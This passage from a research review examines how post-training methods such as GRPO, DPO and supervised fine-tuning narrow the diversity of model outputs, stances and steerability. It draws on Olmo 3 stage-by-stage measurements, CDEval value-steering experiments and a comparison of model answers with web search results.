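| Generator | Preference model | Perceptual distance | Distance from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
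| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 0.128 | 56.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | HPSv3 | 0.163 | 34.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | PickScore | 0.138 | 68.7 |

When the same generator was trained on HPSv3, its images were about 27% further apart than when it was trained on PickScore, and they stayed closer to the original model's output. This suggests that the choice of preference model affects how much diversity falls, although the two runs may have reached different stages of optimisation. The table has no row for the generators before this training, so it does not show how much diversity either one lost. Liu and colleagues show the decline only as a curve over training.

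They also left the KL penalty out of the baseline because it slowed the improvement in quality so much that they could not compare methods at equal quality. The baseline is therefore the form of GRPO most likely to lose diversity. Adding a bonus for rare kinds of image and a different penalty on drift raised perceptual distance by 14–19% at similar or slightly better quality, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable.

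The parallel is limited because image generators and language models work differently. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and Liu and colleagues found that the first third of those steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Those early steps fix the overall composition, and the later ones mostly add detail. A language model writes one token after another and can change direction halfway through an answer. In both settings, each output gets its own score, which gives no credit for being unlike the others.

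### Narrowing without a judge, and runs that found none

GRPO narrows models even when every correct answer earns the same reward, so a biased judge cannot fully explain the loss of diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses problems with several verifiably different solutions, so a program can count the kinds of correct answer without judging their wording. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, a model became more accurate while its correct answers concentrated on one of the six. Across four families of open models, solution diversity fell substantially under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, so omitting it is not enough to prevent narrowing on these tasks. A judge that prefers one kind of answer would add to the narrowing.

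By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning stage of the Olmo 3 reasoning model increased diversity of meaning on most of their tasks, mainly in programming and summarisation. That stage mixed verifiable rewards with judged chat prompts, so it is not a clean test of a subjective reward, and earlier stages had already reduced the model's diversity. But it is an important exception because it comes from a full training recipe whose developers were not using it as a baseline for a diversity method.

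RISE-RL is also a partial exception. On Qwen3-4B, it used its special guidance for only the first 80 of 280 training steps, then ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty for the remaining 200. The judge still rated the final model slightly more varied than the original. Perhaps the early guidance increased variety enough to offset a later loss. The result at least shows that a long period of GRPO on judged prompts does not always leave a model less varied than it started.

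### How strong the evidence is

Most of the baseline results come from papers that propose a way to preserve diversity. Such papers look better if ordinary GRPO does badly, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Those who saw no narrowing would also have had less reason to write such a paper. These incentives don't make the measured losses false, and the chat and role-play results come from separate research groups using different models, rewards and measures. The losses were usually large, but they may overstate what a careful developer would see with a well-chosen KL penalty and early stopping.

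Repeated training runs would help show how reliable these results are. The Darling comparison used one trained model per method and size, and Rajendhran and colleagues also used a single random seed. Hou and colleagues evaluated each model three times, which captures the randomness of sampling and judging but not of training. In toy experiments by Lochab and colleagues, chance alone decided which of three equally good answers took over, so a second training run could keep a different set of answers, or more of them.

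The language models in these experiments range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and only the Darling paper used models above 14 billion. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The larger Llama model lost a smaller share of its answers than the smaller one, but two models from one family, with very different starting points, cannot establish a trend with size.

The experiments also shouldn't be ranked by their diversity numbers. The counts of 2.08 distinct answers on NoveltyBench and 1.98 clusters in role-play come from different prompts, sampling procedures and rules for what counts as different. Temperature matters too, since raising it can restore some variety but lower quality. The Darling paper sampled its models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and plain GRPO still had a worse trade-off between quality and diversity than the version that rewards diversity. Comparing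 models across temperatures is more informative than a single count at one temperature, but the other papers rarely do this for their plain GRPO models.

These experiments also do not isolate the effect of GRPO itself. Only Cao and colleagues measured diversity under both PPO and GRPO on the same judged task, and their results were mixed. The Darling paper includes a DPO-based method that kept 4.34 distinct answers on the 8B model, but that method deliberately selects diverse answers, so its result does not show how ordinary DPO would perform. A fair test would train models with PPO, GRPO and DPO using the same reward, prompts and starting model, and compare their diversity at the same level of quality.

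There is good evidence that GRPO with a quality reward can remove much of the diversity remaining in an already post-trained model, both in the ideas and content of general chat and in role-play responses. Plain GRPO reduced diversity by 22% to 61%. The evidence is weaker for literary style. There are signs of a shared ornate manner, but none of these papers gives a clear before-and-after figure for plain GRPO. The losses in role-play include changes of style, but the embeddings do not separate these from changes of content.

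These experiments provide almost no evidence about the diversity of political or moral viewpoints. NoveltyBench includes some subjective questions, but the Darling paper reports one average over all kinds of prompt, which doesn't distinguish missing arguments against a car ban from missing jokes or wallet shops. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) is more relevant because it applies GRPO to questions on which people in different roles may disagree. But its reward includes terms for both accuracy and diversity, so its results cannot show what happens without the diversity term.

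To measure the loss of viewpoints directly, researchers would need to train a model with plain GRPO on contested questions, using an ordinary judge or reward model, and label the position taken in many sampled answers before and after training. For the car question, the labels would show whether the model had stopped arguing against a ban or had only stopped digressing about trams.

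## How much of the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning

The GRPO experiments above began with models that had already been through post-training, so they measure how much of the remaining diversity GRPO removed, but not how much the earlier stages had removed. Early evidence pointed to reinforcement learning. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned reward model, left models less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the loss affected both repeated answers to one prompt and answers to different prompts. The finding predates GRPO, and a comparison with fine-tuned models cannot show how much diversity fine-tuning itself had removed. Khoriaty and colleagues note that the study could not be directly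 replicated because its sampled answers were not released.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after every training stage, so researchers can measure diversity before and after each one. Karouzos and colleagues measured it in 13 copies, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, three come from the reasoning model (Think) and three from the plain assistant (Instruct). The other six, called RL-Zero, come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested topics.

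The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only 5 of the 66 points that Instruct lost, and it gave Think back 4 points.

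The order of the stages affects these figures, because an early stage has more diversity to remove. Instruct had 39% of the base model's diversity left when reinforcement learning began, so losing 5 points meant losing about 13% of what remained. In RL-Zero, reinforcement learning came first and still removed little diversity, which suggests that order is not the whole explanation. But the RL-Zero models had not improved much either, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its original diversity. They got 50–61% of school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models.

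### The training-data explanation

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples with answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate those answers closely, so if the teachers write alike, the model's answers will vary little. Diversity fell by at least 45% on every task, so the researchers suspect that similarity among the teachers' answers mattered more than which prompts the data contained.

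Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and drew on more sources, including several GPT models. It restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. DPO then removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

The two recipes differ in more than their number of teachers, so this comparison does not prove that using more teachers preserves diversity. Both models also ended at nearly the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data may slow the loss without raising the final level, although they advise developers who value diversity to use more than two teachers.

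Some of the loss at the fine-tuning stage may come from reinforcement learning in another model. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO, and a student model trained on its answers can pick up any narrowing that GRPO caused. The study did not measure the teachers' diversity, so it cannot show how many of Think's 62 points came from the teachers' reinforcement learning.

To test whether Think gives similar answers because it writes out its reasoning first, the researchers also suppressed the reasoning and sampled again. On stories, embedding distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model, and on contested topics it barely changed. Their detailed results contain exceptions to their claim that diversity did not recover on any task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, a judge preferred these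 summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries.

### Which rewards the Olmo 3 models received

The results from Karouzos and colleagues have some bearing on subjective objectives, because an LLM judge scored the responses to general-chat prompts during the reinforcement-learning stage. They nonetheless describe that stage as using verifiable rewards.

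Much of that judging was not very subjective, because the judge had reference answers to compare against. The exam questions had them, and *Olmo 3* reports that the developers also extracted them for one set of chat prompts. The judge probably scored quality without a reference only on the WildChat prompts, which made up 7% of all prompts for Think and 11% for Instruct.

Reinforcement learning also did little to improve chat. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 43.9 after fine-tuning, 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the model had already learned to write answers that the reward judge, Qwen3 32B, would score highly, because Qwen3 32B had also written the preferred answers in Think's DPO data. If most answers already score well, their scores differ little and provide a weak training signal.

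The RL-Zero-General model may be a better test. Karouzos and colleagues call its rewards "general" without describing the scoring. Because the main Olmo 3 recipe uses an LLM judge for general chat, a judge probably supplied at least part of the reward here. Across the 15 tasks, this model kept about 87% of the base model's embedding distance, the lowest share among the six RL-Zero models. The table compares RL-Zero-General with the finished Think model. The last two columns show how often an LLM judge preferred each model's answers to the base model's.

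| Task | Base distance | RL-Zero-General distance | Think distance | RL-Zero-General preferred | Think preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.319 | 0.155 | 0.146 | 77% | 84% |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.372 | 0.091 | 63% | 94% |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.199 | 54% | 97% |

On general instructions, RL-Zero-General came close to Think in quality, and its diversity fell by half, to almost Think's level. On stories, its quality and diversity hardly changed. This pattern suggests that the RL-Zero models' average diversity is high partly because they learned so little, and that reinforcement learning can narrow a base model considerably on tasks where it improves the answers.

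Two other results weaken that reading. First, an RL-Zero model trained on code and another trained on checkable formatting instructions fell almost as far on general instructions, to 0.178 and 0.176, without a comparable gain in quality. Second, RL-Zero-General lost less diversity, or none, by other measures on the same task. Its Vendi Score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, and its score on the contradiction-based measure rose from 0.68 to 0.85.

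Karouzos and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail rewards for code narrow a model more than general rewards do. This is true on the programming tasks, where the model trained on code kept 90% of the base model's diversity and RL-Zero-General kept all of it. Over all 15 tasks, however, the model trained on code kept 88% and RL-Zero-General kept 87%. A reward may therefore narrow answers mainly on the kind of task it scores.

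### Whether base models already favour a few answers

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the similarity starts even earlier, in pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. After fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity also changed little, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next.

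To test whether fine-tuning creates this similarity or exposes it, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, the model clearly used one image more often than any other, although the fine-tuning data had not supplied that image.

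The next experiment added one metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48–92% of the new answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model did not adopt metaphors based on food at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

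In a further test, Fortier and colleagues found that repeating the food metaphor for time five to seven times was enough to teach it, so their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one is too strong. Real fine-tuning sets can contain millions of answers, so a habit shared by two teachers could recur thousands of times.

Their most striking result involved no training. When they gave base models the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions varied widely. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The effect was weaker for some topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image appeared in 16–31% of answers, depending on the model.

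These results suggest that some of a base model's diversity comes from uncertainty about what kind of text it is continuing. Given the car question, it might write a letter to a newspaper, a council report or a forum argument, and each would tend to express different opinions. Fewer continuations are likely when the text looks like an assistant's reply, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write that kind of text every time. Part of the 62-point loss in Think may therefore come from settling on a kind of text that the base model would also write with little variety.

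Metaphors on five topics are a narrow basis for a general claim about pretraining, and a model's stock image for time reveals little about the opinions it gives on policy. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text in detail. In a preliminary check, an image's frequency in that text did not by itself predict whether the models favoured it. The favoured image also sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant, so later training had some influence on it.

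The explanations based on fine-tuning data and on pretraining could both be true, but they suggest different remedies. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem directly. Instruct partly recovered after broader fine-tuning, which is evidence against their view, but Think and Instruct ended at similar levels, which supports it. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from many.

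### The same pattern in OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues found a similar sequence in OLMo 2, the previous generation of the family. They drew ten answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage and applied their measure of surprise and coherence. They used one set of general instructions and one set of prompts from NoveltyBench.

| Stage | General instructions | NoveltyBench prompts |
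|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 76% of the total fall in diversity on general instructions and 63% on the NoveltyBench prompts. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 3% and 5%, respectively. The split is similar in Olmo 3 Instruct, although the measure, prompts and model generation all differ.

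The researchers were testing for the diversity loss that others attribute to RLHF, but OLMo 2's final stage uses verifiable rewards rather than learned ones, so its small effect does not contradict the older finding. The measurement also covers only the beginnings of long answers, because they limited each answer to 100 tokens and then cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length. Two essays on the car question that open alike and reach opposite conclusions could therefore look almost identical. To avoid comparing very short fragments, they dropped 111 of the 300 prompts, though the decline also appeared in the full set without the cuts.

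### Why a learned reward can still cause a sharp fall

None of these stage-by-stage studies includes a final stage trained entirely on a learned reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, plain GRPO with such a reward reduced the number of distinct answers by 61% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been post-trained. This large loss is consistent with the small losses in Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 if the amount of narrowing depends on what the reward scores.

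In the Llama run, the reward model scored the answers to every prompt. In Olmo 3, most prompts had checkable answers, so reinforcement learning put little direct pressure on the model's answers to chat or creative prompts. Its effect could be much larger on the tasks it did score. On school mathematics, Instruct's embedding distance fell 45% during reinforcement learning, from 0.141 to 0.078. Part of that drop reversed an earlier rise during DPO, but the final distance was still 26% below the level after fine-tuning. Think's answers to the same task did not narrow further during reinforcement learning, but their distance had already fallen to 0.052.

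The type of reward could also matter, since a reward model rarely produces the ties that a pass-or-fail check does. Unlike Olmo 3, the Llama run divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, though it also kept a KL penalty that Olmo 3 dropped. Because the runs differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

Instruct was also trained on preferences between answers before reinforcement learning began. Its DPO data included pairs that a GPT model had judged, and DPO reduced diversity by 23 points. Whether a model is trained on preferences may therefore matter more than the stage at which this happens. Think lost little diversity under DPO, but that does not rule this out, because fine-tuning had already left it with little to lose.

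The percentages also use different starting points. If reinforcement learning had removed 61% of the diversity that Instruct still had, the loss would have been about 24 points of the base model's diversity instead of 5. This conversion is rough because one study counted distinct answers and the other measured embedding distance. Even so, the 38 points lost in fine-tuning would have been the largest single loss. A developer who kept diversity constant throughout reinforcement learning would therefore still have a much narrower model than the base.

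## Loss of viewpoints and of the ability to adopt them

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from loss of steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt a stated perspective when instructed to, and it is lost when such instructions stop working or work only with stronger or less natural prompting. For example, a model that gives everyone the same recommendation about car bans may still make the case against them when a user asks for it.

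Suppose every answer to the plain car question recommends a phased ban. A user then writes, "Answer as a shopkeeper who opposes any ban." If the model argues that position competently, its default has collapsed but the user can still get the opposing view. If the shopkeeper in the answer ends up supporting a phased ban after two paragraphs, however the user words the request, the model has also lost steerability and the user cannot get that view from it.

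The theory of reward maximisation doesn't predict whether steerability survives. Its formulas treat each prompt separately, so training on the plain question would leave the answers to the shopkeeper prompt unchanged. A real network uses the same parameters for both prompts, so training on one can change the answers to the other, and only an experiment can show how much.

### Training a model towards one side of a value

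Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. For example, one question asks whether to plan a trip in detail, which reflects wanting structure, or leave the itinerary open, which reflects tolerating uncertainty.

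For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family, to see whether the effects extended to new topics.

These main experiments applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model to Llama-3.1. None used GRPO. Because each question allowed only two answers, the researchers could compute the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of sampling. These runs had no groups or advantages, so neither sampling noise nor GRPO's rescaling of small reward differences affected the results.

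They measured the model's default by asking the question with no perspective specified. To test steerability, they described one pole as a principle, told the model to answer by it without exception, and then did the same with the other pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions. After three passes of fine-tuning towards one pole, it chose that pole by default on practically all of them and was steerable on 0.9%, giving the trained answer whichever principle the prompt stated. On questions about work and family, topics it had never trained on, it chose the trained pole by default 99% of the time and was steerable on 1%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Training had evidently changed how the models treated the value itself, not just their answers to particular questions.

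The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balance and 7 meant full agreement with the pole being measured. Llama's default score for the trained pole rose from 4.00 to 6.09. When Llama was told to argue for the opposite pole, its score for that pole fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side. The multiple-choice result therefore exaggerates the loss, because a model that almost never selected the opposing option could often still argue for it, though less strongly than before.

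### How the strength of training matters

DPO showed that a collapsed default need not bring a loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained pole almost every time at every setting, but with a KL weight of 2 it remained steerable on more than 80% of questions. With a weight of 0.05, steerability fell below 25%. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse, so these figures are converted.)

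In the reinforcement-learning runs, a weaker KL penalty moved the models' default answers further toward the rewarded pole. The final models chose that pole on 52% of questions with a KL weight of 0.2, which was barely more than before training, on 69% with a weight of 0.05, and on 90% with a weight of 0.02. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every weight, and faster when the penalty was weaker.

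In free text, however, a stronger penalty did not protect steerability. The average score for following instructions fell from 6.28 to 4.31 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and to 5.38 with a weight of 0.001. The penalty may have failed because it compared only the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers, so the rest of the model's output could drift. This result may not hold for ordinary GRPO, which applies its penalty to everything the model writes.

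The researchers also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With a quarter reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's pole higher on 83–100% of unseen questions, depending on the dimension and the test set. At the weakest penalty, the trained models then chose that pole 93% of the time, compared with 92% when every label agreed. The reward models had learned a general preference for the majority's pole and applied it even to questions like those with reversed labels, so the minority's preference had largely disappeared from the reward before reinforcement learning began.

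With 45% reversed, the default reached 70%. The two answers' rewards typically differed by only 0.01 or less, and the reward models favoured the majority's pole on only about two-thirds of unseen questions. Each question here had one label, with one side winning on some questions and the other side on the rest, whereas in the 55–45 splits of the earlier calculations, raters disagreed over the same pair of answers.

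### Why the models stopped following instructions

A model might fail to answer from a requested perspective because it can't identify the answer that fits, or because it can but still answers according to its own preference. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the model a principle and two answers and asked which answer matched the principle. They counted a question as recognised if the model chose correctly for both poles. Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11% in the fine-tuned Llama models, and the model failed to recognise most of the questions on which steering failed. On a smaller number, it identified the right answer but did not give it.

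They then trained the collapsed models only on recognition questions, which required the model to match answers to principles but not to adopt a perspective. The table shows the results for Llama, including a repeat of the experiment with opinion-survey questions on which two groups of Americans hold opposite majority views. The political pair was very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, and the religious pair was atheists and Protestants. The default before training is 50% because it is averaged over runs towards both sides.

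| Questions | Stage | Trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| | After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Politics | Before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| | After one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
| | After recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |
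| Religion | Before training | 50% | 42% | 14% |
| | After one-sided training | 89% | 32% | 19% |
| | After recognition training | 89% | 78% | 78% |

Recognition training restored steerability on cultural values while mostly keeping the trained default. In free text, it raised the score for following instructions to 6.63, above its original level. But after this training, one of the twelve models kept its trained default on only 35% of questions, and another gave usable free-text answers only 21% of the time. The researchers point out that part of the gain may come from practice on a similar task, because the recognition prompts were worded like the steering prompts.

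The results do not establish that failure to recognise a view causes failure to adopt it. Before training, Llama failed recognition on 24% of the cultural questions and steering on only 12%, so it was steerable on at least half of the questions where it failed recognition. On the political questions, one-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Recognition may be one useful way to recover a lost perspective, even if it is not what the model originally lost.

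The political results are the most relevant to contested opinions, and they show a milder loss than the cultural results. They also start from a worse position, since the untrained Llama gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions and could follow both groups' positions on fewer than half. The religious results come from only 50 test questions, so each question shifts them by two percentage points.

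Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, so their figures do not show how much the results vary between runs. They also chose a reward that always favoured one side, to isolate its effect. Commercial assistants are trained on many objectives at once, including following requests to write from a given point of view. A judge that rewards compliance with those requests would work against the loss of steerability.

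### Evidence from group-sampled training

In two additional runs, Dierking and colleagues did use a GRPO-style method. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight free-text answers to each question, a learned reward model scored them, and the program normalised the scores within each group. One reward model rewarded competitive achievement and the other rewarded indulgence. Between the first saved checkpoint and the end of training, the default probability of the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97% in the achievement run and from 82% to 91% in the indulgence run.

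This is direct evidence that group-sampled training with a learned reward can push a model's default to one side of a value. But the reward model was trained on labels that unanimously favored that side, so the runs do not show how far a general judge of quality would move the default. Each run also rewarded the model for matching a target spread of positions on a second dimension, a method called stance-distribution matching. Steerability was not reported for either run.

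De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) study a more ordinary kind of subjective reward in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained Gemma-4 4B to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, assigning it one of five ethical frameworks each time, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The model wrote eight arguments per prompt and judged every pair itself, in both orders. Training used GRPO's group sampling and clipping with a KL penalty but did not divide by the standard deviation.

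The arguments became more prescriptive, with words such as "must" and "should" appearing more often and concessions introduced by "though" or "even if" appearing less often. Most of these changes went in the same direction under all five frameworks, so the reward favoured a style of arguing more than a particular moral theory. Fewer concessions could mean that individual answers give less room to opposing considerations. On separate moral scenarios, however, the trained model described cases as ambiguous slightly more often (19.1% of the time, compared with 16.0%).

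This study's main results, on consistency, deference to the user and accuracy, show that the model committed more firmly to its verdicts, but not whether it came to favour one set of them. No known study compares the positions a model takes on contested questions before and after GRPO training that uses an ordinary judge or reward model. The losses of diversity measured after GRPO in general chat and role-play make a loss of viewpoints plausible, but its size on political and moral questions is unknown.

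Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 models before and after all of post-training. On PRISM prompts, which cover contested topics, the finished Think model's embedding distance was 78% below the base model's, compared with an average drop of 62% across all tasks. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because most of Think's loss of diversity across tasks came during fine-tuning.

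Even after the 78% fall, Think's sampled answers tended to contradict one another. Answers from Instruct, the plain assistant, no longer contradicted one another more than they agreed, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of stance as well as of form. Think's contradictions are harder to interpret. Suppose one of its answers says that a car ban would ruin small shops and another says that shops would gain customers. A contradiction score does not distinguish between two well-argued positions and a model that asserts whatever suits the sentence it is writing.

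### Predicting where people disagree

To present several views fairly, a model needs some idea of where people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) tested this ability by showing models a text and asking what share of human annotators would give it a certain label. The labels concerned hate speech, three kinds of emotion and which of two chatbot answers was more helpful. The paper compared the DeepSeek-R1 series, which it treats as trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, with conventional assistants built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

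The R1 models came closer than the conventional models to the human split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on texts where a third to a half of annotators held the minority view. They came closer in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts, where people mostly agreed. In a sample of 40 cases where the two kinds of model diverged, R1 usually treated the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model took people's different backgrounds into account.

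The result depends partly on how the conventional assistants are prompted. When neither kind of model saw worked examples, the assistants did better than R1 on all five datasets if the prompt asked them to reason step by step, but worse on four of the five if it did not. On helpfulness, their average error in the predicted share was 20 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 24 for R1.

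The study also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Most of the R1 models are smaller networks trained to imitate the largest one's answers, so they did not go through its reinforcement learning. The rewards were verifiable, not subjective, and predicting that 40% of people would call a post hateful is a different task from writing what those people would say. Ni and colleagues suggest that practice on problems with a single right answer makes a model worse at questions with several, an explanation that is consistent with the evidence but that the study did not test.

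### Whether a narrow default is a fault

Developers often want a narrow default when a user gives no context, since post-training exists partly to make good answers reliable and bad ones rare. Two people who ask whether they may break a promise to a dying relative could reasonably object if one is told yes and the other no by chance. A model that gives dangerous advice in one answer out of ten is worse than one that never does, even if the second scores lower on diversity. A default can also be narrow because every answer gives the same balanced survey, so no reader misses a view.

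Some variation is also just inconsistency. When the two options in morally ambiguous scenarios appeared in reverse order, the model of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. This drop is not a loss of viewpoints, because the order of the options is no reason to change a verdict. But the trained model's verdicts were not clearly better. It accepted a user's framing of a situation more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

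In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that moral reasoning does not need training methods that preserve variety. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, using a small judge model to score answers against expert-written rubrics. FlowRL, a method that spreads probability over answers in proportion to a function of their reward, did not beat the best reward-maximising method. When they mapped high-scoring answers by meaning, the moral answers were usually more tightly clustered than the solutions to mathematical problems.

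Their results are less favourable to plain GRPO than that conclusion suggests. FlowRL scored higher than GRPO on both models and both parts of the benchmark (0.60–0.72 compared with 0.53–0.60). DAPO, the GRPO variant with looser clipping, scored highest overall, at 0.67–0.76. These scores measure the average quality of answers, so a model that always took the same side could score very well. The clustering appeared in a map comparing six example cases from each field, where two answers that weigh the same considerations but reach opposite verdicts may lie close together. Zhang and colleagues show that good scores on moral rubrics do not require variety, but they leave open whether users lose defensible positions.

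Making a model steerable does not fully solve the problem of a narrow default, because it helps only people who already know that another view exists. Someone who has not heard the argument against a car ban cannot request it. Training may also create a default that nobody chose. A developer might want the model to summarize car bans neutrally, but a judge that slightly favors compromises could teach it to recommend one. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, training on one set of topics changed the default on others, so a preference learned from questions about travel or education could affect advice about family life without anyone deciding that it should.

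A model also doesn't have to settle on one side. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on American survey results. On unseen questions, its average distance from the public's distribution of answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. Raising the sampling temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so part of the improvement came from making the model less certain, not from learning what people think.

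These arguments support different defaults for different questions. Consistency matters most when one answer is correct or safe, or when a request needs a single decision. Where reasonable people disagree, an answer that sets out several positions can be both consistent and broad. A default that takes one side is easier to defend if the model will argue the other sides well when asked, and the DPO and recognition-training results suggest that a model can have both such a default and this ability. Checking only the default, or only steerability, would miss part of the loss.

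## What narrowing does to the range of perspectives users meet

Someone who asks a chatbot about car bans usually reads one answer and cannot tell that other users got much the same one, so the loss of diversity is visible only across many users. Suppose 1,000 people each ask once. If 45% of the model's answers recommend a full ban, about 450 people read that recommendation, but if only 1% do, about 10 people read it. A drop of that size is possible in theory. Under the standard objective with a KL weight of 0.04, a 55–45 split among raters left the minority answer with less than 1% of the model's responses.

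People also hear about views from each other, but this helps much less once a view is rare. If ten friends each ask once, the chance that at least one of them reads the case for a full ban is 99.7% when 45% of answers make that case, and under 10% when 1% do. A user who asks for four more answers after the first has about a 5% chance of seeing a view that 1% of answers express.

These figures apply to the case where everyone uses the same model and words the question the same way. They also leave out what people would have read without a chatbot, which would often have been web search results.

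### Language models compared with web search

Wright and colleagues compared the two sources on 155 topics, ranging from nuclear weapons to public figures and historical events in 12 countries. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, and the 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims. The baseline claims came from up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic.

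Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps at Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against language models becoming steadily narrower. Even so, every model scored below web search. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged an effective number of 2,621 different claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 sampled pages captured a smaller share of the web's claims than the sampled answers did of each model's claims.

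Wright and colleagues tested every model both with and without retrieved web pages. Answers from memory scored roughly 940 on average, and retrieval added about 657. Larger models did worse, with small models scoring about 219 higher than medium-sized ones and large models about 186 lower. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same material, but they did not test this.

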